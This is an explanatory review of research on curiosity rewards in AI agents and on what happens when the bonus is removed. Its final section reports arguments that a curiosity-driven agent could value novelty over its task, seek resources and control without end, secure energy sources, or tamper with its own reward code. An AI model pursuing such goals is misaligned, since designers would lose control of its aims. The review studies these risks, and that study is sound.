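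A fleet of this kind can explore even if none of its members is curious. In posterior sampling, for example, each robot picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as though it were true, without needing to place any value on finding out. If ten robots face the two levers, each has a 0.4 chance of acting on the hypothesis that the second lever yields 90. The chance that at least one of them pulls it is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 percent, and if one does, all ten can learn the answer.

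This moves exploration from the robots' goals to the procedure that runs the fleet. It might suit Byrnes, since no single robot would be torn between saving a man from a fire and watching him burn. The drawback is that each robot pursues its hypothesis until it succeeds or fails, and Branwen compares the robots to closed-minded fanatics. A manufacturer can accept losing a few robot cats this way, but the method is much less attractive for an agent that runs a power station.

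Branwen also points out that simple randomness works surprisingly well for many artificial agents. But it becomes hopeless as tasks get longer. If the key robot must choose correctly between two doors 20 times in a row, a robot that moves at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, and a large fleet could make that many. With 50 choices, it will succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Branwen's other suggestion is to learn from people, who have recorded an enormous amount of their own exploring, including foolish stunts. Agents built on language models start with much of that record.

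### The case for keeping the drive

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in an online exchange with Byrnes that general intelligence almost requires intrinsic motivation. He groups curiosity with empowerment, a drive to have as much influence as possible over what happens next. An agent with this drive maximises the mutual information between its actions and the future state of the world, which is how much you can learn about one from the other. His main argument is that rewards are sparse. The score is barely enough to train an agent on Atari games, and not enough for some of them, while the real world has no score. He adds that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to seek knowledge and influence.

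That last point also supports Byrnes's position, because if almost any goal leads a capable agent to seek knowledge, the agent does not need a separate reward for seeking it. Sparse reward is a bigger problem for agents that cannot yet plan. Byrnes and Cannell largely agree about those agents, and both expect an AGI to need the curiosity drive early in training. Cannell also considers intrinsic motivation unsafe by itself, and thinks designers should use it to get learning started, not as an AI's only or final goal.

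Byrnes and Cannell disagree about where curiosity leads. Byrnes worries that a purely curious agent could spend eternity running Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 is a simple rule for colouring rows of squares, and it generates endlessly complicated patterns. He suspects a young AGI would also need an innate drive to pay attention to people and their language. Cannell thinks a drive for empowerment would avoid the problem. If Byrnes is right, curiosity may be insufficient early in training as well as unnecessary later.

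A reader of *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* accepted that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked how it would become a superintelligence without a curiosity drive. Curiosity drives add to an agent's reward and let it improve through free play, so the reader expects powerful AIs to have them unless developers work quite hard to avoid it. This is compatible with Byrnes's proposal, which would keep the drive until the agent can plan without it. But developers would then have to recognise when an agent has reached that point.

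Another objection is that even a very capable agent can't foresee everything worth knowing. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a person who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. The person could not have justified digging by calculating the value of that particular patch. They reply that an agent can learn how often investigating such things turns up something valuable. Suppose that one odd patch in 200 hides something worth $1,000. Then the average patch is worth $5, and the agent should dig whenever digging costs less than $5, even though it has no idea what it will find. In their example, the AI always investigates strange squawking from the bathroom, investigates discoloured ground only when that takes little effort, and adjusts both habits as results come in.

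The reply works if the agent can learn the one-in-200 figure. It could get the figure from human history, or from the holes it dug while it still had a curiosity drive. In a field that nobody has explored, it would have to guess. If the guess is too low, it may never be corrected, because an agent that never digs gets no evidence that digging is worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would need far fewer examples than evolution did, and that human curiosity sets a low standard anyway. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning when he was angry, and students today are often bored by the physics of lightning, which is far more useful.

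### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

If a bonus compensates for bad planning, it should become less useful as planning improves. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three short dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the others. The researchers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and limited how many steps ahead it could plan. It never needed to plan more than 8 steps ahead.

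A bird that plans 4 steps ahead can see a worm 6 steps away, but none of its plans reach the worm, so all its options look equally good and it wanders at random. The researchers added a reward for actions the bird had not recently taken in its current position. At each planning depth, they searched for the best balance between this reward and the food reward.

The extra reward helped greatly at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. At a depth of 8 or more it made no difference, because the food reward alone already produced the best behaviour. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never need a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

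Their next experiment complicates Byrnes's view. This bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on the same square, and it did not remember where it had looked. With the food reward alone, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 167. With the best extra reward, it ate one every 13 steps. A bird that could remember where it had looked, and plan accordingly, ate one every 9 steps.

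Unlimited foresight was useless to this bird without memory. An agent could therefore be very capable in one respect and still depend on its curiosity bonus because it is weak in another. The bird would also continue to need the bonus, because the worms keep moving. The researchers note that for agents with some kinds of limits, the best policy is to keep exploring indefinitely.

In a third experiment, the best extra reward was nearly the opposite of curiosity. The bird's sensors could not distinguish two squares inside a dark room, so its model of the room stayed wrong however often it went there. The best extra reward penalised places where the model kept failing (weight −0.963) and gave only a small bonus for actions the bird had seldom tried (weight 0.047). The bird learned to walk around the room and ate more than six times as many worms as with the food reward alone. A bonus for prediction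 error would probably have led it into the room.

The researchers built these small worlds to expose particular limits, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about larger agents. But the experiments suggest that before removing a bonus, designers would need to know which of the agent's weaknesses it has been compensating for, which is a more exact question than whether the agent is "capable".

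### Learning to explore from the task reward

An agent that trains on many related tasks might learn good exploration habits from the task reward alone. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that this happens under three conditions:

1. Tasks repeat, so that something the agent learns early is useful later.
2. The agent remembers what happened in earlier rounds.
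3. Training gives the agent credit for rewards that its discoveries bring in later rounds.

The researchers tested the idea on a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained to predict the reward of each possible action from a record of recent events. In one test, the agent chose among three levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The chances changed every 30 rounds on average. The agent scored 0 if it did as well as random choice and 1 if it always chose the best lever.

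Without any bonus, the agent scored 0.70. Posterior sampling, used here by a single agent, scored 0.61, and a strategy that occasionally chooses at random scored 0.50. When the levers changed after every round, the agent's score fell to 0.04, which is not clearly better than chance. It also fell to about zero when the researchers cut the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens (the units of text a language model reads) to 32. The agent needed more memory in a second test, where it had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Limiting its memory to 256 tokens, which had been plenty for the levers, lowered its score on the lake from 0.67 to 0.12.

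The third condition mattered less. When training ignored all later rounds, the agent did about as well on the levers as before, and its score on the lake fell only to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's predictions vary almost at random while it has little evidence, so the agent tries different levers at first and switches less as evidence builds up. If so, some of its exploring is a fortunate side effect of uncertainty and involves no judgement about what information is worth.

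The agent also never had to find the levers or the far side of the lake on its own before it could learn from them, because its training data came from random actions and the researchers filled its memory with random experience before each test. The result therefore supports the later half of Byrnes's suggestion, in which an agent that already has broad experience explores without a bonus. It doesn't show how an agent would get that experience in a world too large for random actions to cover. Even on the small lake, the agent sometimes never found the goal or wasted time walking into walls.

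*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) removes the bonus by judging a policy on the best result of several attempts. Ordinary training uses the average result of one attempt. Suppose exactly one of two buttons gives a reward of 1, and it is the right-hand button with probability 0.75. An agent with one attempt should always press the right-hand button, for an average reward of 0.75. An agent judged on the better of two attempts should press the right-hand button 75 percent of the time, which raises the average of that better result to about 0.81. Once it knows which button gives the reward, it should press only that one.

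On a set of simplified Atari games, this method did better than a standard method with a bonus for keeping choices random. On Craftax, a larger and more open-ended game, the two did about equally well. The comparison did not include curiosity bonuses for novelty or surprise. The agent gets no reward for exploring, but its training objective still gives it a reason to vary its behaviour, so removing every such incentive would require changing the objective too.

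Task reward can also teach an agent not to explore. In the two-lever example with ten pulls left, a beginner that cannot yet use what it discovers might try the second lever and then pick between the two at random. Its expected total is 48 + 9 × 51.5, or about 512, which is less than the 550 it would get by never exploring. Trying the second lever raises the expected total only if the agent then chooses the better lever more than about 62 percent of the time. A beginner therefore learns to avoid the second lever and never gets the practice that would make exploring worthwhile.

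Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that established methods fall into this trap and do not escape it with longer training. One of their tests resembles the levers, with a first option whose reward is always above average but below the best. An agent trained on its total reward across all rounds collected 56, compared with 123 for posterior sampling. HyperX, a method that adds a bonus for novel situations and gradually reduces it to zero during training, did poorly in two other sets of environments. The bonus can help an agent that rarely finds a reward, but training on the task reward still discouraged this agent from exploring, because exploring lost it points.

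Their own method trains one policy to score as highly as possible with the information it has, and another to explore. The exploring policy is rewarded when the first policy then scores higher than before. The researchers combine the two only after training, with a fixed number of exploring rounds followed by rounds that use the results. The combined agent collected 128 in the lever test. The exploring policy does have its own reward, but it is for information that improves the score, so watching a noisy television would earn it nothing.

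## What happens to task performance when the curiosity reward is cut?

Researchers usually measure what a curiosity bonus contributes by training two copies of an agent, one with the bonus and one without, and comparing their task performance. This shows how much performance an agent loses by never having had a curiosity drive, whereas Byrnes suggests removing the drive later.

Removing a curiosity bonus after training can affect performance very differently from training without one. A key-finding robot that never had a bonus may never have opened the right drawer, and so not know there is a key to find, while one that loses its bonus after months of searching still knows where keys turn up. Comparing agents trained with and without a bonus can therefore exaggerate how much performance is lost by removing it. The comparison could also hide a loss, because an agent can come to depend on its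 bonus. The *Super Mario Bros.* agent that Pathak and colleagues trained on curiosity alone got worse when its bonus ran out.

### Sixty-one Atari games

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, training agents on 61 Atari games. Some agents received only the game's own rewards, and others also received a random network distillation (RND) bonus for unfamiliar images. Both groups learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves the policy in small steps. Each agent trained on about 49 million frames of its game, or twice that for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers ran each method at least five times per game and recorded each run's median game score over its last 100 episodes. They used the bonus weight that worked best overall for every game.

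Chen and colleagues calculated a probability of improvement rather than averaging scores across games, because a good score is 21 in *Pong* and hundreds of thousands in *Up'n Down*. In each game, they compared every run that had the bonus with every run that didn't, and counted 1 if the run with the bonus won, ½ for a tie and 0 if it lost. With five runs of each kind, there are 25 comparisons. If the runs with the bonus win 15, tie 2 and lose 8, the probability of improvement is 16/25, or 0.64.

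For a randomly chosen game, and one random run with the curiosity bonus and one without, the probability that the curious agent scored higher was 0.49, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. In the 60 games with listed average scores, the bonus raised the average in 29, lowered it in 29 and made no difference in two.

A result so close to one half might suggest that the bonus hardly matters. In fact it had large effects in both directions:

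| Game | Task reward only | With RND bonus | With RND bonus and rescaled task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 |
| *Pitfall* | 0 | −2.7 | −6.1 |
| *Time Pilot* | 19,545 | 9,181 | 21,409 |
| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent without the bonus almost never scored a point. In *James Bond*, where rewards are easy to find, the agent scored 70 percent lower with the bonus than without it. A bonus doesn't always help when rewards are hard to find, since in *Pitfall* the agents with and without it both scored nothing.

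For the last column, the researchers divided each game's rewards by a running measure of how much they vary, which gave them a similar scale across games. This removed the loss in *James Bond*, which suggests that the loss came from the balance between the two rewards, not from the bonus itself. But even with rescaling, the curious agent scored only about a quarter as much as the agent without the bonus in *Elevator Action*, and in *Gopher* the bonus now lowered the score instead of raising it.

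Chen and colleagues tested whether giving each game its own bonus weight would help, and found no choice that worked consistently. They tried five weights in each of six games, ranging from ones that made the bonus much smaller than the task reward to ones that made it much larger. In *James Bond*, the weights ran from 0.1 to 2,000, and a weight of 23 made the two rewards roughly equal. Making the rewards roughly equal greatly improved the score in *James Bond* but lowered it in *Yars' Revenge*. In *James Bond*, an agent whose bonus was larger than its task reward also did better than one whose bonus was much smaller. Too much curiosity therefore doesn't fully explain the loss in that game, and the researchers found the relationship between weight and score unintuitive. The best weight may also change as an agent learns, and a fixed weight can't allow for this.

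### The distracting corridor

Chen and colleagues also built a small two-dimensional world to show how a bonus can keep an agent from a reward it would otherwise find. The agent sees only the 5×5 pixels around itself. It earns 1 point for every step at a goal near the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contains red dots, which move to new random positions at the start of each episode. The dots are worth no points, but the agent keeps earning an RND bonus from their changing positions.

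Suppose that walking along the corridor earns an average bonus of 0.02 per step. An agent that has reached the goal will prefer the goal, because it is worth fifty times as much. But an agent that has never seen the goal has found no other reward to compare with the bonus, and every trip along the corridor strengthens its preference for going there. It may never get far enough from the corridor to find the goal.

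Over five runs, the agents with the curiosity bonus explored the corridor and scored lower than agents with only the task reward. A third group, whose learning algorithm adjusted the weight of the bonus automatically, did slightly better than the task-only agents. Chen and colleagues think this may be because some of the agents without any bonus failed to reach the goal, so a little curiosity may have helped even in an environment designed to make it look bad.

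The experiment shows that a bonus can distract an agent, but not how often this happens elsewhere. It also shows why an agent's score with the bonus is a poor baseline for judging the effect of removing it. If the bonus is holding the agent back, cutting it could raise the score, provided the agent then leaves the corridor.

### An earlier benchmark

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different learning method in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). Many papers had reported record scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they had often changed the agent, the training time and the bonus all at once. Taïga and colleagues kept the agent and training time fixed, training Rainbow, an agent that learns the value of each action, on 200 million frames per game with pseudo-counts, a prediction-error bonus or RND.

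They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent normally takes the action it rates highest but acts at random with probability ε. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames, so for almost all of training only one action in a hundred was random.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, simple ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while agents with bonuses reliably reached 2,500 points and those with one kind of pseudo-count reached about 5,000. But in the five other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in *Gravitar* they did clearly worse. In easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while RND and the prediction-error bonus only matched ε-greedy. The comparison may be a little unfair to the bonuses, because the researchers tuned the bonus settings only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but a designer with a new task wouldn't know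 the right settings in advance either.

Taïga and colleagues point out that researchers had labelled these games "hard" because an older, weaker agent failed at them. A better agent may not need a special exploration method for some of them. In *Venture*, for example, Rainbow did about as well without a bonus as with one, whereas the PPO agent that Chen and colleagues used scored eleven times as much with a bonus as without one. How much an agent loses without curiosity therefore depends on how it learns as well as on the game. A later version of the work, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), suggests that even the recent gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* might come more from changes in the agents' architecture than from better exploration.

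Both benchmarks tested bonuses from 2018 and earlier on small networks that learned each game from scratch, so their results don't establish how today's agents would perform. They are still useful because they compared many games under the same conditions, including games where the bonus might fail as well as games chosen to show its strengths.

### Go-Explore: novelty outside the agent's reward

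A bonus isn't the only remedy for an agent that fails at *Montezuma's Revenge* without one. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) solved the game with a method called Go-Explore. They argue that agents with ordinary bonuses fail because they can lose track of a promising area before they finish exploring it, and because they can fail to get back to it when they keep trying new things on the way. For example, an agent with a 5 percent chance of making a random, ruinous move at each step will complete a 100-move route in only 0.6 percent of attempts.

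Go-Explore's first phase works as follows:

1. The program shrinks each game image to a coarse picture and treats similar pictures as one "cell". It keeps an archive of every cell it has reached, with the best sequence of actions for getting there.
2. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells it has seen less often.
3. It returns to that cell by restoring a saved state of the game, so nothing can go wrong on the way.
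4. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps, usually repeating the previous action, and adds any new cells to the archive.

In a second phase, a neural network learns to play from the best recorded sequences. The researchers add randomness to the game during this phase so that the network can't succeed by replaying a recording.

The final players beat the average human score in all 11 games that the researchers studied most closely. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they averaged 43,791, while the best earlier method averaged 11,618. They averaged 6,954 in *Pitfall*, where earlier methods had scored no points under the same rules. When the researchers defined cells by the player's room, position, level and keys instead of by coarse pictures, the average in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose above 1.7 million, higher than the human world record.

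This version of Go-Explore has no curiosity bonus, but it still favors novelty. The program chooses a cell with a probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of times it has seen the cell. It is therefore five times as likely to pick a cell it has seen 3 times as one it has seen 99 times. The formula is almost the same as the count bonus, but here the count decides where the program starts exploring and does not reward the player. The network that finally plays the game learns from the discoveries without receiving a reward for novelty.

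That resembles what Byrnes hopes for, since novelty-seeking gathers the experience and an agent that was never rewarded for novelty then uses it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the final network scored more than the first phase, 43,791 against 24,758, partly because it could combine the best of ten recordings and refine them. But the network is a new agent, and nobody removed a drive from it. It also doesn't have to explore any further once it has learned the game.

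Restoring a saved state is impossible outside a simulator, so Ecoffet and colleagues built another version that has to travel back to its chosen cell. This version does change the reward, giving its policy 1 for reaching each successive cell on a recorded route and 3 for the last one. It averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using cells defined by rooms and positions. While exploring, it sometimes followed its policy toward a chosen goal and sometimes acted at random. Both methods worked equally well at the start of training, but by the end the policy had found about four times as many new cells as random actions had. Exploration therefore improves as an agent gains skill, which supports the idea that a capable agent could need less help than a beginner.

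The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO without a bonus found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count bonus found none in two billion, because it never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore found ways to reach every shelf within 20 million frames, and 99 percent of the networks that then learned from its recordings succeeded. Comparing only PPO's scores with and without the bonus would suggest that curiosity made no difference to this task, even though the arm lacked exploration.

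### DreamerV3: milestones and a model of the world

*Minecraft* is a much larger test. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, dig for iron, smelt it and then mine deep underground, in a different random world each time. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report that DreamerV3, the third version of their agent Dreamer, was the first to collect diamonds without human examples or a training schedule of gradually harder tasks. All ten of its training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of play. None of the three other algorithms they tested found any.

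Dreamer has no curiosity bonus. Three things help it explore instead.

Dreamer learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its policy by practising on the model's predictions. The model learns from everything the agent sees, even when there is no reward. Stopping Dreamer's internal representations from learning to reconstruct what it saw hurt performance across 14 tasks far more than stopping them from learning about rewards.

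The training objective also includes an entropy term, a small reward for keeping action choices random, whether or not they lead anywhere new. With ten equally likely actions, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. Dreamer multiplies this by 0.0003, so the term is worth about 0.0007 per step. Hafner and colleagues scale down large task rewards so that they don't outweigh this term, but leave small ones unchanged to avoid amplifying noise. The agent therefore varies its actions more while rewards are scarce and less once it finds them.

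Finally, the task reward guides the agent through the intermediate steps. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the agent receives 1 point the first time it reaches each of 12 milestones in an episode, from the first log to the diamond. Suppose an agent that has mastered one milestone has a 1 percent chance per attempt of reaching the next by accident. It will need about 100 attempts for each milestone and 1,200 for all twelve. If only the diamond earned a reward, the agent would have to reach all twelve by accident in a single attempt, with a chance of one in 10²⁴.

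The *Minecraft* result therefore shows that an agent can solve a very long task without a curiosity bonus if its designers can specify the intermediate steps. The researchers did not test whether Dreamer would have found a diamond if only the diamond had been rewarded, or whether a bonus would have sped it up. Even at the end of training, Dreamer obtained a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which replaces much of the early exploration with recordings of people playing *Minecraft*. The agent learns from these first and then practises inside its world model.

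### Comparisons from 2026

Recent experiments help explain the old split between games. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compared agents with and without bonuses on three small tasks. The experiments covered five kinds of neural memory, an agent with no memory, and two bonuses that reward novelty within the current attempt, with ten runs of each combination.

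In one task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off the path, it goes back to the start, so it has to remember where it went wrong. When the only reward was for crossing, agents with memory succeeded 14 to 20 percent of the time. Adding one of the curiosity bonuses raised the two best designs to 56 and 63 percent, but two older designs gained only 3 or 4 percentage points, and the agent without memory dropped from 6 percent to zero. A bonus can lead an agent to useful information, but it doesn't help the agent remember it.

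The researchers then changed the reward and left the path alone:

- With an extra 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, the same two designs reached 75 and 67 percent without a bonus. Adding the bonus made four of the five memory designs worse.
- With a tiny reward for stepping on squares the agent already knew, which came just as often, success without a bonus fell to between 2 and 7 percent. The bonus brought the two best designs back to 55 and 62 percent.
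- With a small penalty for each step off the path, every agent without a bonus learned to stay on squares it knew to be safe, and none ever crossed. Either bonus got the best designs moving again, even though one was worth less than a third of the penalty.

Whether an agent needs curiosity depends on whether the task reward guides it toward what it has to learn, rather than on how rare the reward is. The first two rewards were equally frequent, but only one taught the agent about the path. The penalty also matters for safety, because people who deploy an agent in the real world will often want to penalise mistakes, and an agent without a curiosity bonus may respond by not trying anything.

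In another of their tasks, the agent has to repeat a list of ten symbols in reverse. It receives the whole list whatever it does, so there is nothing to seek out, and neither bonus made a meaningful difference.

The kind of bonus matters as well. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. In early tests, a novelty bonus did not clearly beat the task reward alone. Metoyer then ran an automated search for a better extra reward. The search chose one that rewards new views and the first time in each episode that the agent picks something up, puts it down, or opens or closes something. This reward beat both the novelty bonus and the task reward alone in a world not used in the search. But only 4 of 20 agents trained with it solved that world, compared with all 20 when the extra reward was specifically for picking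 up keys and unlocking the door, so more precise guidance from the designer again helped more than general curiosity.

But when agents could take an additional action that collected Metoyer's extra reward without doing anything useful, their average success during training in one world fell from 83 to 14 percent, lower than with no extra reward.

Two larger comparisons had different results. On Craftax, Nishimori and colleagues trained an agent on the best of several attempts, without any bonus, and it was competitive with agents that had an RND bonus. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent built on a language model had to mix paints into a particular colour in a text-based science simulation. When the researchers removed the intrinsic reward from training, learning levelled off at a lower score. When they halved or doubled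 the reward's weight, or replaced it with RND, the agent reached about the same final level as with the original reward. This is a single task, but it suggests that a language model's background knowledge doesn't always make up for a missing bonus.

### What decides the cost

Training without a curiosity bonus hurts performance most when an agent rarely comes across the task reward by chance and nothing else leads it there. An agent with no bonus scores almost nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it has neither frequent rewards nor anything to guide it to them. By contrast, milestones guide Dreamer in *Minecraft*, an archive guides Go-Explore, and human recordings guide Dreamer 4. When an agent can already learn what it needs from the task reward, a bonus adds little and can hurt performance, as it did on the invisible path once the agent earned points for progress.

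This pattern is only a tendency. Curiosity did not help in *Pitfall* or with the robot arm, where rewards were extremely hard to find, because seeking new things did not lead the agent to the right ones. Theory does not guarantee that it will, and Viteri and colleagues extend their result about novelty and surprise to some rewards for empowerment and information gain.

The pattern is encouraging for Byrnes's suggestion, because a capable agent could supply much of the missing guidance itself. It may know the intermediate steps toward a solar cell, or be able to work them out. But most of these agents started with no knowledge of their task, and the experiments didn't test whether such knowledge would have replaced the bonus.

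### Known tasks and new ones

Removing a drive could reduce an agent's performance on tasks it has learned, or its ability to learn new ones. Nearly all of these experiments measured how well an agent did at the task it had trained on, so they tell us more about performance. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers left out the bonus from the start instead of removing it from a trained agent. Still, the results give reason for optimism. In about half of the Atari games, agents without a bonus did at least as well as agents with one, and Go-Explore's final players did very well at hard games without any reward for novelty.

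No one has tested whether an already capable agent can learn something new without its bonus. Each agent had to learn its game as a beginner, and Byrnes agrees that curiosity is necessary at that stage. Metoyer's unfamiliar world tested the reward, but every agent there also started from scratch. A direct test would give the same new task to a skilled agent and to a copy of it without the bonus. A high score in *James Bond* is very little evidence of which would learn faster.

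## What does a curiosity reward make an agent want, and is that dangerous?

An agent can score well at its task and still have learned to value novelty for its own sake. Most learning algorithms receive the extrinsic reward and the curiosity bonus as a single sum, so nothing in the signal distinguishes what the designers care about from the temporary aid. Metoyer cites earlier research which concluded that the two kinds of reward lie on a continuum. The process that teaches the key robot to value keys will therefore also teach it to value whatever earns a bonus.

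### How a bonus becomes a preference

Suppose a flickering screen hangs in one corner of the building, and the robot earns a bonus of 1 for every step it spends watching. The screen never becomes predictable, so the bonus never fades. The robot keeps its value estimates in a table with one entry per place, and after each step it corrects the entry for the place it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

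This is the common method described earlier, called a temporal-difference update. The learning rate, α, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target, r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next place. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the bonus enters the table as follows:

1. After the first step at the screen, the target is 1 and the old estimate is 0, so the new estimate is 0.1.
2. After the second step, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, and the estimate rises to 0.199.
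3. The estimate keeps rising until it equals its own target, which happens at 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. After 100 steps it has reached 6.3.
4. The doorway next to the screen pays no bonus, but it leads to the screen, so its estimate climbs toward 0.9 × 10 = 9. The place before the doorway climbs toward 8.1, and a place ten steps from the screen toward 3.5.

The robot now has a reason to head for the screen from anywhere nearby, and much of that reason lies in its value estimates for places where it never received a bonus.

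Now the designers set λ to zero. On the next visit the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 9.9. Each visit removes only 1 percent because the target is itself calculated from the inflated estimate. After 100 visits the screen still has a value of about 3.7, and it takes about 460 visits to bring it below 0.1. In the earlier example, the robot's estimate for unopened doors fell ten times as fast because the robot expected no further reward after looking inside. A learned preference for a lasting source of novelty therefore takes longer to unlearn than one for single surprises, and longer still if the agent is far-sighted. With γ at 0.99, the screen would be worth 100, and each visit after the cut would remove only 0.1 percent.

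If the robot never goes back to the screen, the screen's value in the table stays at 10. Suppose that from where the robot stands, fetching a key is worth 12 and going to the screen is worth 10. The robot will fetch keys, and its designers will see no sign of curiosity. When there are no more keys to fetch, the robot will go to the screen, because that will be the highest-valued option left.

Most modern agents use a neural network instead of a table, and a network uses the same weights to estimate the value of many places. If the network has learned to associate flickering with reward, it will overvalue flickering screens in buildings the robot has never entered. Unlearning can spread in the same way. In the simplest case, where the estimate depends only on the flicker, 100 unrewarded visits to one screen also lower the value of every other screen to 3.7.

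In real networks, training on one thing can disturb what the network has learned about another. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) treats fine-tuning these agents as largely a problem of preventing forgetting, and its experiments include an agent trained with a random network distillation (RND) bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forgetting might erase a preference for novelty sooner than the table suggests. But it can also erase useful skills, so the robot may forget the way to the lost-property office before it loses its preference for novelty.

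The policy can keep a habit after the value estimates become accurate. Once the screen's value is zero, the main pressure against pausing there is the delay in reaching the key. A ten-step pause lowers the key's value by 65 percent when the discount factor γ is 0.9, which strongly discourages pausing, but by less than 10 percent when γ is 0.99.

### When the bonus is worth more than the task

A reward of r at every step has a total discounted value of r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The online essay *Goal Hijacking* uses a version of this formula to argue that an agent could come to value intrinsic reward far more than anything its task offers.

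Suppose the screen gives a bonus of only 0.02 per step, while picking up the key gives a reward of 1 and ends the search. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, watching the screen forever is worth 0.2, and the robot will leave it for any key within 15 steps. If γ is 0.99, watching forever is worth 2, and the robot will stay at the screen even with the key in front of it, because picking up the key would end the bonuses.

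A fading bonus is much less of a threat. If the screen's bonus started at 0.02 and was divided by the square root of the number of visits, watching the screen would be worth about 0.33 at the same discount, a third of the value of the key. Whether a bonus fades can therefore matter more than its initial size.

*Goal Hijacking* extends the argument to agents that can do much more than watch a screen. Such an agent might learn that resources, information and control over its surroundings predict future bonuses, and keep acquiring them without end. If it could reach the code that computes its reward, it might set its own bonus to the maximum.

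*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, describes a related trap in which agents with a drive for empowerment could become obsessed with a switch that has many settings, because it is easy to control and responds at once. According to the agenda, every information-based reward has a similar problem, and changing the agent probably can't solve it. That may be too pessimistic about curiosity bonuses, since those based on information gain or learning progress can fade when the agent watches a television showing random noise.

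The agenda proposes that the environment could solve this problem. People addicted to video games still have to stop to eat, and an agent low on energy would have to leave its switch to find more. This might work well for an office robot with a battery, but it gives a powerful agent a motive to secure an energy source so that it can get back to the switch. The agenda itself predicts that agents competing for resources would have to keep finding new things to control, or defend the ones they have.

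### How trained agents behave

Researchers have usually judged curiosity bonuses by the agent's score. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) instead measured what the agents did. They trained agents in small grid worlds with no bonus or with one of three: a count bonus, the intrinsic curiosity module (Pathak and colleagues, 2017), or a reward for keeping action choices random. They repeated each combination of world and bonus condition ten times. Unusually, they tried to choose worlds that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they could compare its ordinary behaviour with that of agents given one.

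They then ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps in each of ten layouts and counted how many steps each agent spent on every square. Policy divergence is the sum of the absolute differences between an agent's counts and those of the agent without a bonus, divided by the number of steps. It is 0 if the two agents divide their time identically among the squares and 2 if they never use the same squares. Half the divergence is the share of an agent's time that would have to move to other squares to match the agent without a bonus.

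| World | Count bonus | Curiosity module | Reward for randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small room with a locked door | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Empty room | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Red and blue doors | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The two curiosity bonuses therefore changed where the agents spent between 14 and 38 percent of their time. Some of this difference would have appeared without the bonuses, because two agents trained in the same way rarely turn out identical, and the comparison doesn't measure how much such agents differ. In each of the two worlds with doors, the agents without a bonus also failed to learn in two of their ten runs, so part of the difference there comes from comparing agents that can do the task with agents that can't.

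Distraction was clearest in the four connected rooms, where agents with any of the three bonuses earned less on average than agents without one. Curiosity ought to have helped there, because the agent and its goal start in random places and the agent has to search. But agents with the curiosity module spent much of their time looking around the first room and its neighbours, and seldom reached the room with the goal. In the empty room, the bonuses made agents cover more ground mainly late in training, when they already knew the best route.

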